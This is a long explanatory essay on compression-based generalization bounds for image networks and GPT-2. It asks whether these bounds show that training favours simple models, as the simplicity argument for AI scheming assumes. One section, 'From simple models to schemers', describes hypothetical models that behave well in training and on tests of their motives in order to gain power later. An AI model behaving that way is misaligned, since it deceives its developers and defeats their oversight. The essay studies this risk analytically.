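# Do compression-based generalization bounds show that deep learning follows Occam's razor, and does that bear on scheming?

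## Description length, generalization bounds and the simplicity argument for scheming

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Machine learning has a precise version of it, in theorems called compression-based generalization bounds. A trained model counts as simple if it can be written down in few bits, and the theorems show that a simple model that fits its training data will probably do well on new data of the same kind. Over the past decade, researchers have used these bounds to prove guarantees for neural networks with millions, and later billions, of parameters.

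Such a guarantee holds because a short description of the network exists. Some researchers go further and claim that deep learning itself follows Occam's razor, meaning that ordinary training finds something close to the shortest description of the data. This claim matters to people who worry that AI systems might deceive their developers, because one argument for that worry starts from the premise that training favours simple models. The questions are therefore whether the success of compression shows that training favours simple models, and whether this would make deceptive systems more likely.

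### Why theory predicted overfitting

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard family of training methods, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Users care about the network's error on new examples. The generalization gap is a model's average error on new data from the training distribution minus its error on the training data. A model that has only memorised its examples overfits, meaning that it has a large gap.

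A model with more parameters than data points seems likely to overfit. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points on a graph, even if they are pure noise, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict an eleventh. Classical learning theory generalises this idea by measuring the capacity of the whole class of functions that a learning method could return, which is roughly the class's flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a class is guaranteed a small gap between training error and error on new data, whatever the data distribution, only if its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee weakens as capacity rises. In neural networks, capacity rises with the number of weights.

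In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones and trained ordinary networks on it. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. On the true labels, networks of the same design had low error on both training and test images. Sterkenburg and colleagues show that the random-label result rules out one explanation for this, that SGD reaches only a small part of what a network could represent and so the effective class is simple. If the effective class were simple, training error would stay close to the error on new data for every labelling. Nobody can predict random labels better than chance, so the training error on them would have been high, but it was close to zero.

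*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that statisticians were fitting models with more parameters than data points in the 1990s. It reproduces the puzzle with a polynomial of order 150, using a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial fits a simple curve to simple data, but it can also fit noise by using its higher-order terms. It is protected from overfitting by its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method choose one hypothesis over others that fit the training data equally well. On this view, a useful theory should examine the particular function that training returned, rather than the size of the class it was chosen from.

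### Measuring the length of a description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A sequence of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, while a sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the sequence itself. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) describe Kolmogorov complexity as the best compression any computable method could achieve, up to an additive constant.

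No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but researchers can compress a network with a stated coding scheme and count the bits. The compressed size, plus the fixed length of the decompression program, is an upper bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity. A small compressed size therefore proves that the network has a short description, but a better scheme might also find a short description for a network that this one compresses poorly.

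An object's complexity also depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant, because any general-purpose language can emulate any other with a translator of fixed length. The constant is negligible for very long objects. But Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff induction* that for one particular object, the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages chosen. A claim that one network is twenty bits simpler than another may therefore be true in one language and false in another.

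A prior assigns weights to hypotheses before anyone sees the training data, and the weights add up to at most one. The Solomonoff prior, based on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, gives a hypothesis of Kolmogorov complexity K a weight of about 2 to the power of minus K. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. This is like choosing a computer's program by coin flips, which produce a given short program far more often than a given long one.

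Codes and priors are two forms of the same thing. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one ends. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses Kraft's inequality, which states that the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords in such a code is at most one. Every prefix-free code therefore defines a valid prior that gives each codeword a weight of 2^(−length), and a file format agreed in advance can be used in place of the Solomonoff prior.

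The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns description length into a rule for choosing models: pick the one that minimises the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Yang and colleagues explain the rule through a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both hold the same inputs, and Alice has to transmit the labels. In their notation she picks the parameters θ that minimise

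L(θ) − log Q_θ(labels | inputs),

where L(θ) is the cost of sending the parameters and Q_θ is the probability that the model then gives to the true labels. Suppose there are 50,000 images in ten equally common classes. Sending the labels one by one costs about 3.3 bits each, or 166,000 bits in all. If Alice has a network that gets every label right with full confidence and fits into 8,000 bits, she can send the network instead and save 95 per cent.

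Almost every random labelling takes close to the full 166,000 bits to send, because there are far fewer short messages than possible labellings. A network that reproduces such a labelling perfectly therefore can't be compressed to much less than that. This means we can distinguish a network that has fitted real labels from one that has fitted noise by their compressed size, but not by the capacity of their architecture, which is the same for both.

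### The bound, step by step

Let R(h) be the expected error of a hypothesis h on new data and R̂(h) its average error on m independently drawn training examples. Let Δ be the width of the range of possible errors on a single example. When the error is the share of wrong answers, Δ is 1. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give an elementary proof that starts with a single hypothesis and then extends to all of them.

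Suppose somebody fixes h before looking at the data. Its training error is then an average of independent measurements, like the result of an opinion poll, and such averages rarely stray far from the truth. Hoeffding's inequality gives the rate: the probability that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by t or more is at most

exp(−2mt²/Δ²).

With 50,000 examples and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the margin t comes to about half a percentage point.

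A trained network does not meet the condition, because training chose it for doing well on these very examples. If a thousand people each flip a coin ten times, somebody will quite likely get ten heads, and it would be a mistake to conclude that this person's coin is biased. The remedy is to demand a margin that holds for every hypothesis at once, so that it covers whichever one training returns. Let δ be the total risk of failure one will accept. Divide it among the hypotheses according to the prior, so that h gets the share P(h)δ, and choose the margin t(h) that makes Hoeffding's probability equal to that share:

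exp(−2m·t(h)²/Δ²) = P(h)δ.

Solving for the margin gives

t(h) = Δ·sqrt((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/(2m)).

The probability that at least one hypothesis breaks its margin is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). That sum is at most δ, because the prior weights add up to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every hypothesis satisfies

test error ≤ training error + Δ·sqrt((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/(2m)).

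Theorists call this the countable-hypothesis bound. It applies to real networks because computers store each weight with finite precision, so a given architecture has only finitely many possible weight settings.

What remains is to put a number on P(h). With the Solomonoff prior, ln 1/P(h) is at most K ln 2. Lotfi and colleagues then replace the incomputable K by the compressed size C in bits:

ln 1/P(h) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

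The small second term covers the bits needed to tell the decoder how long the description is. The bounds assume that the encoder and decoder both have the architecture and the random starting weights, so the description has to cover only what training added. Choices made after seeing the data require extra bits. A researcher who tries sixteen compression settings and reports the best must add four bits to identify it.

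With m = 50,000 images, δ = 0.05 and a network that compresses to C = 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), C ln 2 is about 5,545, 2 ln C is about 18 and ln 1/δ is about 3. Dividing their sum, 5,566, by 2m = 100,000 and taking the square root gives a penalty of about 0.236, or 23.6 percentage points. If the network makes no mistakes on its training images, its error on new ones is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 23.6 per cent. Guessing at random among ten classes would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the bound is non-vacuous, meaning that it guarantees better performance than random guessing. Cutting δ to 0.001, which raises the confidence to 99.9 per cent, adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the penalty.

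A network with a million parameters stored at 32 bits each has a C of 32 million, so the penalty is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this bound is vacuous. For ten classes and 50,000 images, the bound beats guessing only when C is below roughly 117,000 bits, even if the network has no training error. A million-parameter network would have to be compressed to about an eighth of a bit per parameter, which is why the approach depends on extreme compression.

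The square root makes the bound somewhat loose for hypotheses with no training error. Goldberg and colleagues use the same counting idea to prove a tighter bound for these hypotheses. A hypothesis with true error above ε has a probability of at most e^(−εm) of classifying m independent examples correctly. Few hypotheses have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them makes no mistakes. If every candidate fits into 8,000 bits, the bound on true error with the same 50,000 images is about 11 per cent.

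Another refinement, the PAC-Bayes bound, applies to a predictor that draws its hypothesis at random from a distribution Q. The penalty then depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty can be smaller when a whole region of weight settings performs equally well, because Q can cover the region and the penalty then leaves out the bits needed to specify a single point in it.

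The prior can be chosen in any way that does not depend on the training data. Wilson says that it need not have generated the true hypothesis and that the training method need not use it. If the prior fits the trained network badly, the bound is loose but still holds. The derivation does not depend on how training found h, so one can train a network with any optimiser, compress the result and compute the guarantee. Because the theorem holds for any training method, a good bound is weak evidence about SGD's inductive bias.

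### From simple models to schemers

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training to advance its own goals, which extend beyond training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word for models that understand how developers are training them and perform well specifically to gain power later. Such a model would also behave well on tests of its motives, so developers might find it hard to detect.

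The simplicity argument for expecting schemers is as follows. Training favours simple models. A capable model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, because doing so helps it keep its goal and reach a position where it can act on it. A great many goals would therefore produce the same good behaviour, but the developers intended only one. The simplest of these goals may well be simpler than the intended one, in which case a preference for simple models would favour a schemer.

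Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, develops the argument in detail but grants that researchers do not understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well. Carlsmith estimates about a 25 per cent chance of scheming in a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model trained by baseline methods, but gives simplicity arguments little independent weight. Carlsmith's main worry is that so many goals would motivate scheming, whichever is simplest. That worry does not depend on the simplicity argument, which would strengthen the case for concern if it were correct.

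To get from compressed networks to schemers one has to establish three claims, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The compressibility claim is that there exist networks that fit real data well and have a short description. A non-vacuous compression bound relies on this claim, and researchers can demonstrate it by producing the compressed file. Goldberg and colleagues draw a related distinction, for learning in general, between whether a short description exists and whether an efficient algorithm can find it.

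According to the selection claim, ordinary training favors networks with shorter descriptions among those that fit the data, roughly in proportion to the Solomonoff prior. This claim could be false even if the compressibility claim is true. Suppose a training method picks at random, without regard to description length, among all the weight settings that fit the data, most of which take millions of bits to write down. A researcher who searched for a compressible network might still find one and prove an excellent bound for it. The bound would be correct, but it would not show what kind of network the random method usually returns.

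A mild preference for smooth functions would be a simplicity bias in the everyday sense, but it need not make a network twice as likely for every bit saved. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simplicity that training might favour. The first is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, and the second is the number of parameters the network uses for that algorithm. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling for expecting SGD to favour simplicity concerns the second kind, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for other work that improves performance. It is an open question how closely using fewer parameters corresponds to having a short program in Kolmogorov's sense.

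The goal claim is that this preference is fine-grained enough to determine which goal a network learns. If goals account for very little of a network's total description length, even a strong preference for short descriptions could leave the goal to other influences, such as the order in which the network learned things. Carlsmith suspects that different goals differ very little in description length once a model has the relevant concepts, since schemers and non-schemers alike need to understand what their developers want.

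The argument for scheming needs all three claims. If no short networks fit the data, training has none to select. If training doesn't select for short networks, their existence has no bearing on what it produces. If that selection doesn't extend to goals, a simple network is as likely to have the intended goal as a different one. The bounds support each successive claim much less than the one before, as the worked example shows. Suppose two networks behave identically on the training data and differ only in their goals, and one goal takes 20 more bits to specify. Under the Solomonoff prior, the network with the shorter goal is about a million times more probable. In the bound, going from 8,000 to 8,020 bits raises the guaranteed limit on error by about 0.03 percentage points.

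## The case that compressibility explains generalization in image networks

Several researchers who compute these bounds think a good bound also explains why deep learning works. Photographs and handwritten digits have a lot of regular structure. A network that has learned this structure doesn't need to store the images one by one, so it has a short description. On this view, the number of parameters is a poor measure of a network's complexity, and Occam's razor applies to deep learning just as it does to simpler models. Their evidence is that the descriptions turned out to be short, and that they become much longer when researchers remove the structure from the data.

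### How a divergence becomes a code length

Most of this work uses the PAC-Bayes bound, which David McAllester introduced in 1999 for predictors that draw their hypothesis at random from a distribution Q. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give it in the following form. Fix a prior P before seeing the m training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

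average test error ≤ average training error + sqrt((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2)/(2m − 1)),

where both averages are over hypotheses drawn from Q. Unlike the prior, Q may depend on the training data in any way at all.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses h drawn from Q. It splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = average of ln 1/P(h) − average of ln 1/Q(h).

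The first part is the average number of bits needed to send a hypothesis drawn from Q, using a code matched to P that uses log₂ 1/P(h) bits for h. (Natural logarithms give the length in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.) The second part is the entropy of Q, which is subtracted from the first. Suppose P gives equal probability to 1,024 weight settings, of which 256 perform equally well. Alice needs ten bits to name one setting. But she doesn't care which of the 256 good ones Bob receives, so she can use eight bits of some other message to choose among them, which leaves a net length of two bits. The divergence between a uniform Q on the 256 settings and the uniform prior is also two bits.

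If Q puts all its weight on a single network h, the divergence is ln 1/P(h), with no discount. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, use this to put a compressed network's file size directly in the bound. Their prior comes from the coding scheme, as in the countable-hypothesis bound. They remark that every compression scheme implicitly ranks models by plausibility, since a good scheme gives the shortest codes to the most probable models.

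### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, produced what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. They used SGD to train fully connected networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks made almost no mistakes on these images and misclassified between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent of new ones.

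Dziugaite and Roy then ran a second optimisation, starting from the trained weights, to find a wide normal distribution of weight settings that still classified the images well. This distribution has a separate variance for every weight. The prior is another normal distribution, centred on the random weights from which training began. The divergence is small if the first distribution is wide and close to those initial random weights. The idea goes back to work on "flat minima" in the 1990s. If a network still works after small changes to its weights, one can write the weights to fewer decimal places.

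For a network with one hidden layer and 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.9 kilobytes. The upper bound on the error was 16.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For a network five times as large, the bound was 22.3 per cent. When the researchers trained the smaller network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats, 39 times as much, and the bound became vacuous.

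The bound was still far above the randomised network's actual error rate of about 3.4 per cent on the test images. Part of the gap may arise because the calculation counts two networks as different even when they differ only by a swap of hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged. The guarantee also covers a randomly perturbed network, not the trained one, although the trained weights lay well inside the cloud of perturbed weights.

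Zhou and colleagues used tools that engineers already used to fit networks onto small devices. They trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, on the full ten-digit version of MNIST. They then deleted all but 1.5 per cent of the weights, rounded the rest to a small set of shared values and encoded the result in 8.1 kilobytes. The network still worked with some noise in its remaining weights, which reduced its effective size by about 1.9 kilobytes, to 6.2 kilobytes. At that size, the certified upper limit on its error was 46 per cent.

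They also obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a realistic network on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compressed a version of MobileNet, a design with relatively few parameters, from 5.9 megabytes to an effective 350 kilobytes. The compressed network classified 65 per cent of its training images correctly. The bound certified an error of at most 96.5 per cent, which guarantees an accuracy of only 3.5 per cent, though that is 35 times better than guessing.

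Zhou and colleagues thought that better compression could make such bounds useful in practice. They said that for a hypothetical ImageNet network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy, an effective size of 30 kilobytes would give a sharp bound. The square-root formula would add a penalty of about 27 percentage points to the training error of 10 per cent, giving a certified error of about 37 per cent, close to the test error of 30 per cent.

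### Training inside a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues shortened the descriptions by changing how they trained the networks. Ordinary training can adjust all D weights of a network independently. They instead write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, w is a list of only d numbers, and P is now a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns (not the prior). It is as if a mixing desk had tens of thousands of sliders and a few thousand master dials, each of which moves every slider by its own fixed amount, and training could turn only the dials. The sender and receiver can generate θ₀ and P from the same random seed, so the description only has to contain w.

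Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2018 to measure how difficult a task is, since harder tasks need more dials. Lotfi and colleagues used the method for compression and built structured versions of P that are much faster to multiply by.

The researchers then round each number in w to one of L values, where L is usually seven. They train w and those values further, together, so that rounding does little damage. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same. They therefore compute the gradient for w as if rounding left each number unchanged.

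Finally, they encode the rounded list by arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values than on rare ones. If p is the list of frequencies with which the L values occur and H(p) is its entropy in bits, the full description takes at most

⌈d·H(p)⌉ + L·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits.

The middle term covers a table that lists the L values and their frequencies. The best result on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, used d = 3,500 and L = 7. Seven values have an entropy of at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, so w takes up to 9,826 bits. The table adds 196 bits and the last term adds 2, for a total of up to 10,024 bits, which matches the reported 1.2 kilobytes.

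The certified error for this network was 58.2 per cent. By the square-root formula, a file of this size adds about 26 points, so more than half of the 58.2 must come from mistakes on the training images. A larger d would allow a better fit but lengthen the file. The researchers try a range of values for d and other settings, keep the combination with the best bound, and add to the file the few bits needed to identify it. The table below gives their results with 95 per cent confidence. In the last column, training started from a network already trained on another dataset.

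| Dataset | Network | d | Compressed size | Certified error | Certified error with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet-5 | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | ResNet-20 | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | small convolutional | 3,500 | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 35.1% |
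| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | small convolutional | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 81.3% |

On ImageNet they compressed the network to 46 kilobytes and obtained a certified error of about 94 per cent. The file was almost eight times smaller than the one from 2018, but the certified error was only two or three percentage points lower.

Much of the progress comes from training in a subspace. When the researchers deleted weights instead, keeping the same rounding and coding, the CIFAR-10 network took 57.8 kilobytes and the bound was vacuous.

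Lotfi and colleagues also report a much lower figure for CIFAR-10, 16.6 per cent, but they don't regard it as an explanation. They trained a network on 80 per cent of the training images, centred the prior on that network and computed the bound on the remaining 20 per cent. The best choice of d was zero, so the final network was the one at the centre of the prior, and the calculation amounted to testing an already trained network on held-out images.

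### What happens when the structure changes

A small compressed size on one dataset could be an artifact of the method, so Lotfi and colleagues changed the data and the networks to see whether the compressed size would change with them.

They first trained a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one, each with about 500,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. The bound was 100 per cent for every value of d. Small subspaces contained no network that fitted the labels, and in subspaces large enough to contain one, the file was larger than the training labels. Sending the 50,000 true labels one by one takes 20.3 kilobytes, while sending the best network and the bits needed to correct its predictions takes 8.6 kilobytes.

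Zhou and colleagues had found a weaker version of the same effect by deleting weights from 56-layer networks. Networks trained on more heavily randomised labels lost training accuracy after fewer deletions. But all of them, even the one trained on completely random labels, could lose half their weights with almost no harm. So a network that tolerates losing many weights has not necessarily learned anything general.

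A convolutional network detects the same local patterns everywhere in an image, which is why it usually beats a fully connected network on photographs. Lotfi and colleagues found that it also had a shorter description and a better bound on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Shuffling the pixels destroyed the local patterns, and the convolutional network then compressed worse than the fully connected one, which doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged.

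Symmetry gave a similar result. The researchers compared two networks with about 1.45 million parameters each, one with built-in eightfold rotational symmetry. The symmetric network was more compressible and had the better bound on rotated digits, but this advantage disappeared on upright digits. The match between the network's built-in assumptions and the data shortened the description.

Transfer learning fits the same pattern. If training starts from a network that already recognises ImageNet photographs, the description only has to cover the changes needed for the new task. The certified error on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.2 to 35.1 per cent, even though the starting network was much larger than the one trained from scratch. The bound doesn't explain how the pretrained network became useful, because the ImageNet training is part of the prior.

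Many researchers believe that the noise in SGD, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data, steers networks towards solutions that generalize. In their last comparison, Lotfi and colleagues repeated the training with every example in every step (full-batch training), which removes this noise. The best certified error on MNIST was 11.6 per cent with SGD and 11.2 per cent with full-batch training. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 74.7 and 75.3 per cent, and for the small convolutional network they were 58.2 and 61.4 per cent. They conclude that SGD's biases may help but are not needed to understand why neural networks generalize. However, both methods searched the same kind of small subspace, where every solution has a fairly short description, so the comparison shows that the noise matters little there but not what it does in ordinary training.

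Lotfi and colleagues conclude from these tests that compression alone can explain many of the ways neural networks generalize. Zhang and Louis (2025) audit the bound in *Position* and dispute this conclusion. The tests do make a good case that compressed size reflects something real about a task, since it changed in the expected direction each time. But the bounds are loose. A guarantee of at most 58 per cent error is compatible with a very poor classifier, so most of the performance that makes these networks useful is still unexplained.

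Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better in practice. As they widened the small convolutional network, its description grew, though more slowly than its parameter count, and the best bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training images. They hope better compression schemes will reverse this pattern. They also say they are not claiming that good generalization implies compressibility.

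Yang and colleagues avoid the separate compression step by having Alice send Bob the labels in blocks. After each block, Alice and Bob both train a network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. Yang and colleagues then take the total number of bits sent and subtract the number the labels would have needed with the final network. The difference, called the regret, is the number of extra bits needed because the network had to learn along the way. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret correlated with the generalization gap at above 0.9.

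This is weaker support for Occam's razor than it may seem. Each network encodes labels it has not yet been trained on, so the regret is close to a running score of test error and should track generalization. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. But that length is measured with a code matched to whatever the training procedure tends to produce, which would give typical networks short descriptions even if they were complicated by any other standard.

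### A flexible model with a soft preference

Wilson, a co-author of the 2022 bounds, uses them in a general account of deep learning based on a distinction between two kinds of inductive bias. A restriction bias rules out some solutions, as when a statistician allows only straight lines. A soft inductive bias allows every solution but favors some over others that fit the data equally well. Wilson argues that one should use a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, and need not follow the traditional advice to restrict the model when data are scarce.

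A small experiment illustrates the advice. Wilson fitted three polynomials to data from three functions of differing complexity, using training sets of various sizes. The first, of order 2, is too rigid for complicated functions, and the second, of order 15, overfits small datasets. The third was also of order 15 but had the same kind of penalty as Wilson's order-150 polynomial. It did as well as or better than the other two on all three functions at every training set size.

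Nobody adds such a penalty when training an ordinary neural network, so the preference must come from somewhere else. Wilson attributes it to the volume of flat regions, where changing the weights has little effect on the error. These regions take up far more of the space of possible weights than sharp ones do, and the difference increases as networks grow. Flat solutions are also easier to compress, so a training method that lands somewhere among the good solutions will usually land on a simple one. Wilson argues that an optimiser would have to be "actively adversarial" to do badly under these conditions, and cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalized about as well as networks trained by SGD.

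If this is right, the random-label experiments are no more mysterious than the order-150 polynomial's ability to fit noise. In 2021 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure meant to explain generalization must come out differently for natural and randomised data. Wilson points out that compression bounds pass this test and classical measures of capacity fail it. Wilson writes that understanding deep learning has never required rethinking generalization.

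Wilson's paper sometimes claims more for the bounds than the 2022 results support. It offers the 16.6 per cent bound on CIFAR-10 as an example of how tight they can be, although Lotfi and colleagues, Wilson among them, had set that figure aside because it did not explain generalization. It also cites the 2022 work for bounds that improve as networks grow. That work did find this over part of the range of widths, with noisy labels and d held fixed, but it found overall that the bounds favour smaller networks.

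All of these papers make the compressibility claim, and for image data they establish it by producing the short descriptions. They differ on the selection claim. Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them, but left open whether SGD generally leads to such places. Zhou and colleagues designed their prior to give models with shorter codes higher probability, but did not measure how often training returns a model with a short code. Lotfi and colleagues did not need the selection claim, because they imposed a short description by confining training to a subspace.

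Wilson does assert a form of the selection claim, writing that neural networks have a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity and that larger ones often have a stronger bias. The support for this comes from the volume argument and from experiments by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, not from the bounds. Wilson calls the reason for the stronger bias in larger models an open question. Wilson also asserts only the direction of the preference, and does not argue that each additional bit halves a network's chance of being the one that training finds, which is roughly what the selection claim requires. None of these papers discusses the goal claim, and their image experiments concern networks that only label pictures.

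## Compression bounds for language models

The systems that might one day scheme are built from large language models, not image classifiers. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the weights to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The usual measure of error is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In base 2, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 10 bits. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so assigning them all equal probability gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

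In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for pretrained language models. They started from the countable-hypothesis bound, but text violates two of its assumptions, and the models are far larger than the image classifiers.

### Fitting text to the theorem

The bound assumes that data points are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not, since "York" is much more likely after "New" than elsewhere. Lotfi and colleagues therefore count each document as one data point, whose error is the average log loss over its tokens. Documents drawn independently from a collection satisfy the assumption even if many of them resemble each other, because independence depends on how they are drawn, not on what they contain. Counting documents instead of tokens makes the sample much smaller. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages they used, has about 9 billion tokens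 but only about 8 million documents.

The bound also needs errors that stay within a fixed range, and log loss has no upper limit. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of almost zero can incur an enormous loss on that one token. The remedy is prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with an even guess over all V tokens:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V.

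Smoothing limits the loss on any token to at most log₂(V/α) bits, or about 18.9 bits when α = 0.1. If the model gave a token a probability of one half, smoothing raises the loss on that token from 1 bit to 1.15. A larger α narrows the range of possible losses, which shrinks the penalty in the bound, but makes the predictions worse. The researchers try eight values of α after training, keep the best one and add three bits to the description to identify it.

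Computing the training error on all 8 million documents would take three days on eight graphics processors. Lotfi and colleagues instead use a random sample of 10,000 documents, which takes 45 minutes on one processor. They apply Hoeffding's inequality a second time to account for the sampling error, which adds about 0.23 bits to the bound with α = 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure.

Model size is the hardest problem. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. Even if each could be stored in a single bit, the penalty with 8 million documents would be about 44 bits per token, nearly three times the loss from random guessing.

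The researchers' answer, SubLoRA, puts one compression method inside another. The outer method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which engineers invented for cheaply adjusting models that somebody had already trained. It keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns only a correction,

W = W₀ + UV,

where U is tall and narrow and V is short and wide. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but if U has four columns and V four rows, the two together have only 6,144. SubLoRA then generates the entries of every U and V from a short list w of d numbers, using a fixed random matrix P as in the subspace training of image networks:

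θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw).

U and V are multiplied together, so the same d numbers can produce weight settings that a flat subspace does not contain. The corrections apply only to the final layer and to some matrices in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. All other weights keep their random starting values. The researchers tried values of d from 5,000 to 200,000, rounded each number to one of 11 or 17 levels and applied arithmetic coding. The resulting file is at most about 2 kilobytes at the smallest d and 102 kilobytes at the largest.

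### What the first guarantee was worth

The table gives the best document-level bounds for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong, and the top-100 error is the share for which the right token is not in its first hundred choices. The last column gives the measured loss on held-out text for the models with the best log-loss bounds. The researchers compressed the ordinary model only by rounding and coding it.

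| Method | Log-loss bound (bits per token) | Top-1 error bound | Top-100 error bound | Measured loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 96.41% | 58.34% | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 100% | 67.26% | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 96.52% | 75.95% | 13.85 |
| Ordinary model | 70.76 | 100% | 100% | 4.35 |
| Guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% | 99.80% | – |

SubLoRA does slightly better than guessing on every measure. A top-1 error bound of 96.41 per cent guarantees that the model predicts at least 3.59 per cent of tokens correctly, which is about as good as always predicting "the". A loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among some 1,500 tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary GPT-2's loss of 4.35 bits. The ordinary GPT-2 writes reasonable sentences, while the SubLoRA model often produces ungrammatical strings of common words and stray punctuation.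 The theorem therefore covers only a model that nobody would use, and gives no guarantee for the ordinary GPT-2.

Lotfi and colleagues also trained four larger versions, with 354 to 849 million parameters. Their log-loss bounds were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, all slightly better than the smallest model's 12.12, even though the researchers had tuned that model's settings much more thoroughly. They conclude that larger models find simpler representations of the same data, but say the mechanism is unclear. This would reverse the pattern in image networks, where smaller networks had better bounds. But the largest improvement is 0.17 bits, the bounds do not improve steadily with size, and the smallest model has the best top-100 bound. The researchers also report that smaller models consistently have better bounds on classification error.

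When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the top-1 bound became vacuous, but the log-loss and top-100 bounds did not. A model can still learn from shuffled text which words tend to occur together, and that is enough to put the right token among its first hundred guesses more often than chance.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

A few months later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) showed how to count every token as a data point. The proof uses the difference, for each token, between the model's expected loss given the preceding text and its loss on the token that actually appeared. Before the token appears, the expected value of this difference is zero, whatever the preceding text was. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's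 winnings in a fair casino. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale can drift, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for sums of independent measurements. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The penalty has the same form as in the countable-hypothesis bound, but m is now the number of tokens and Δ is a type of average, over the tokens, of the range of possible losses.

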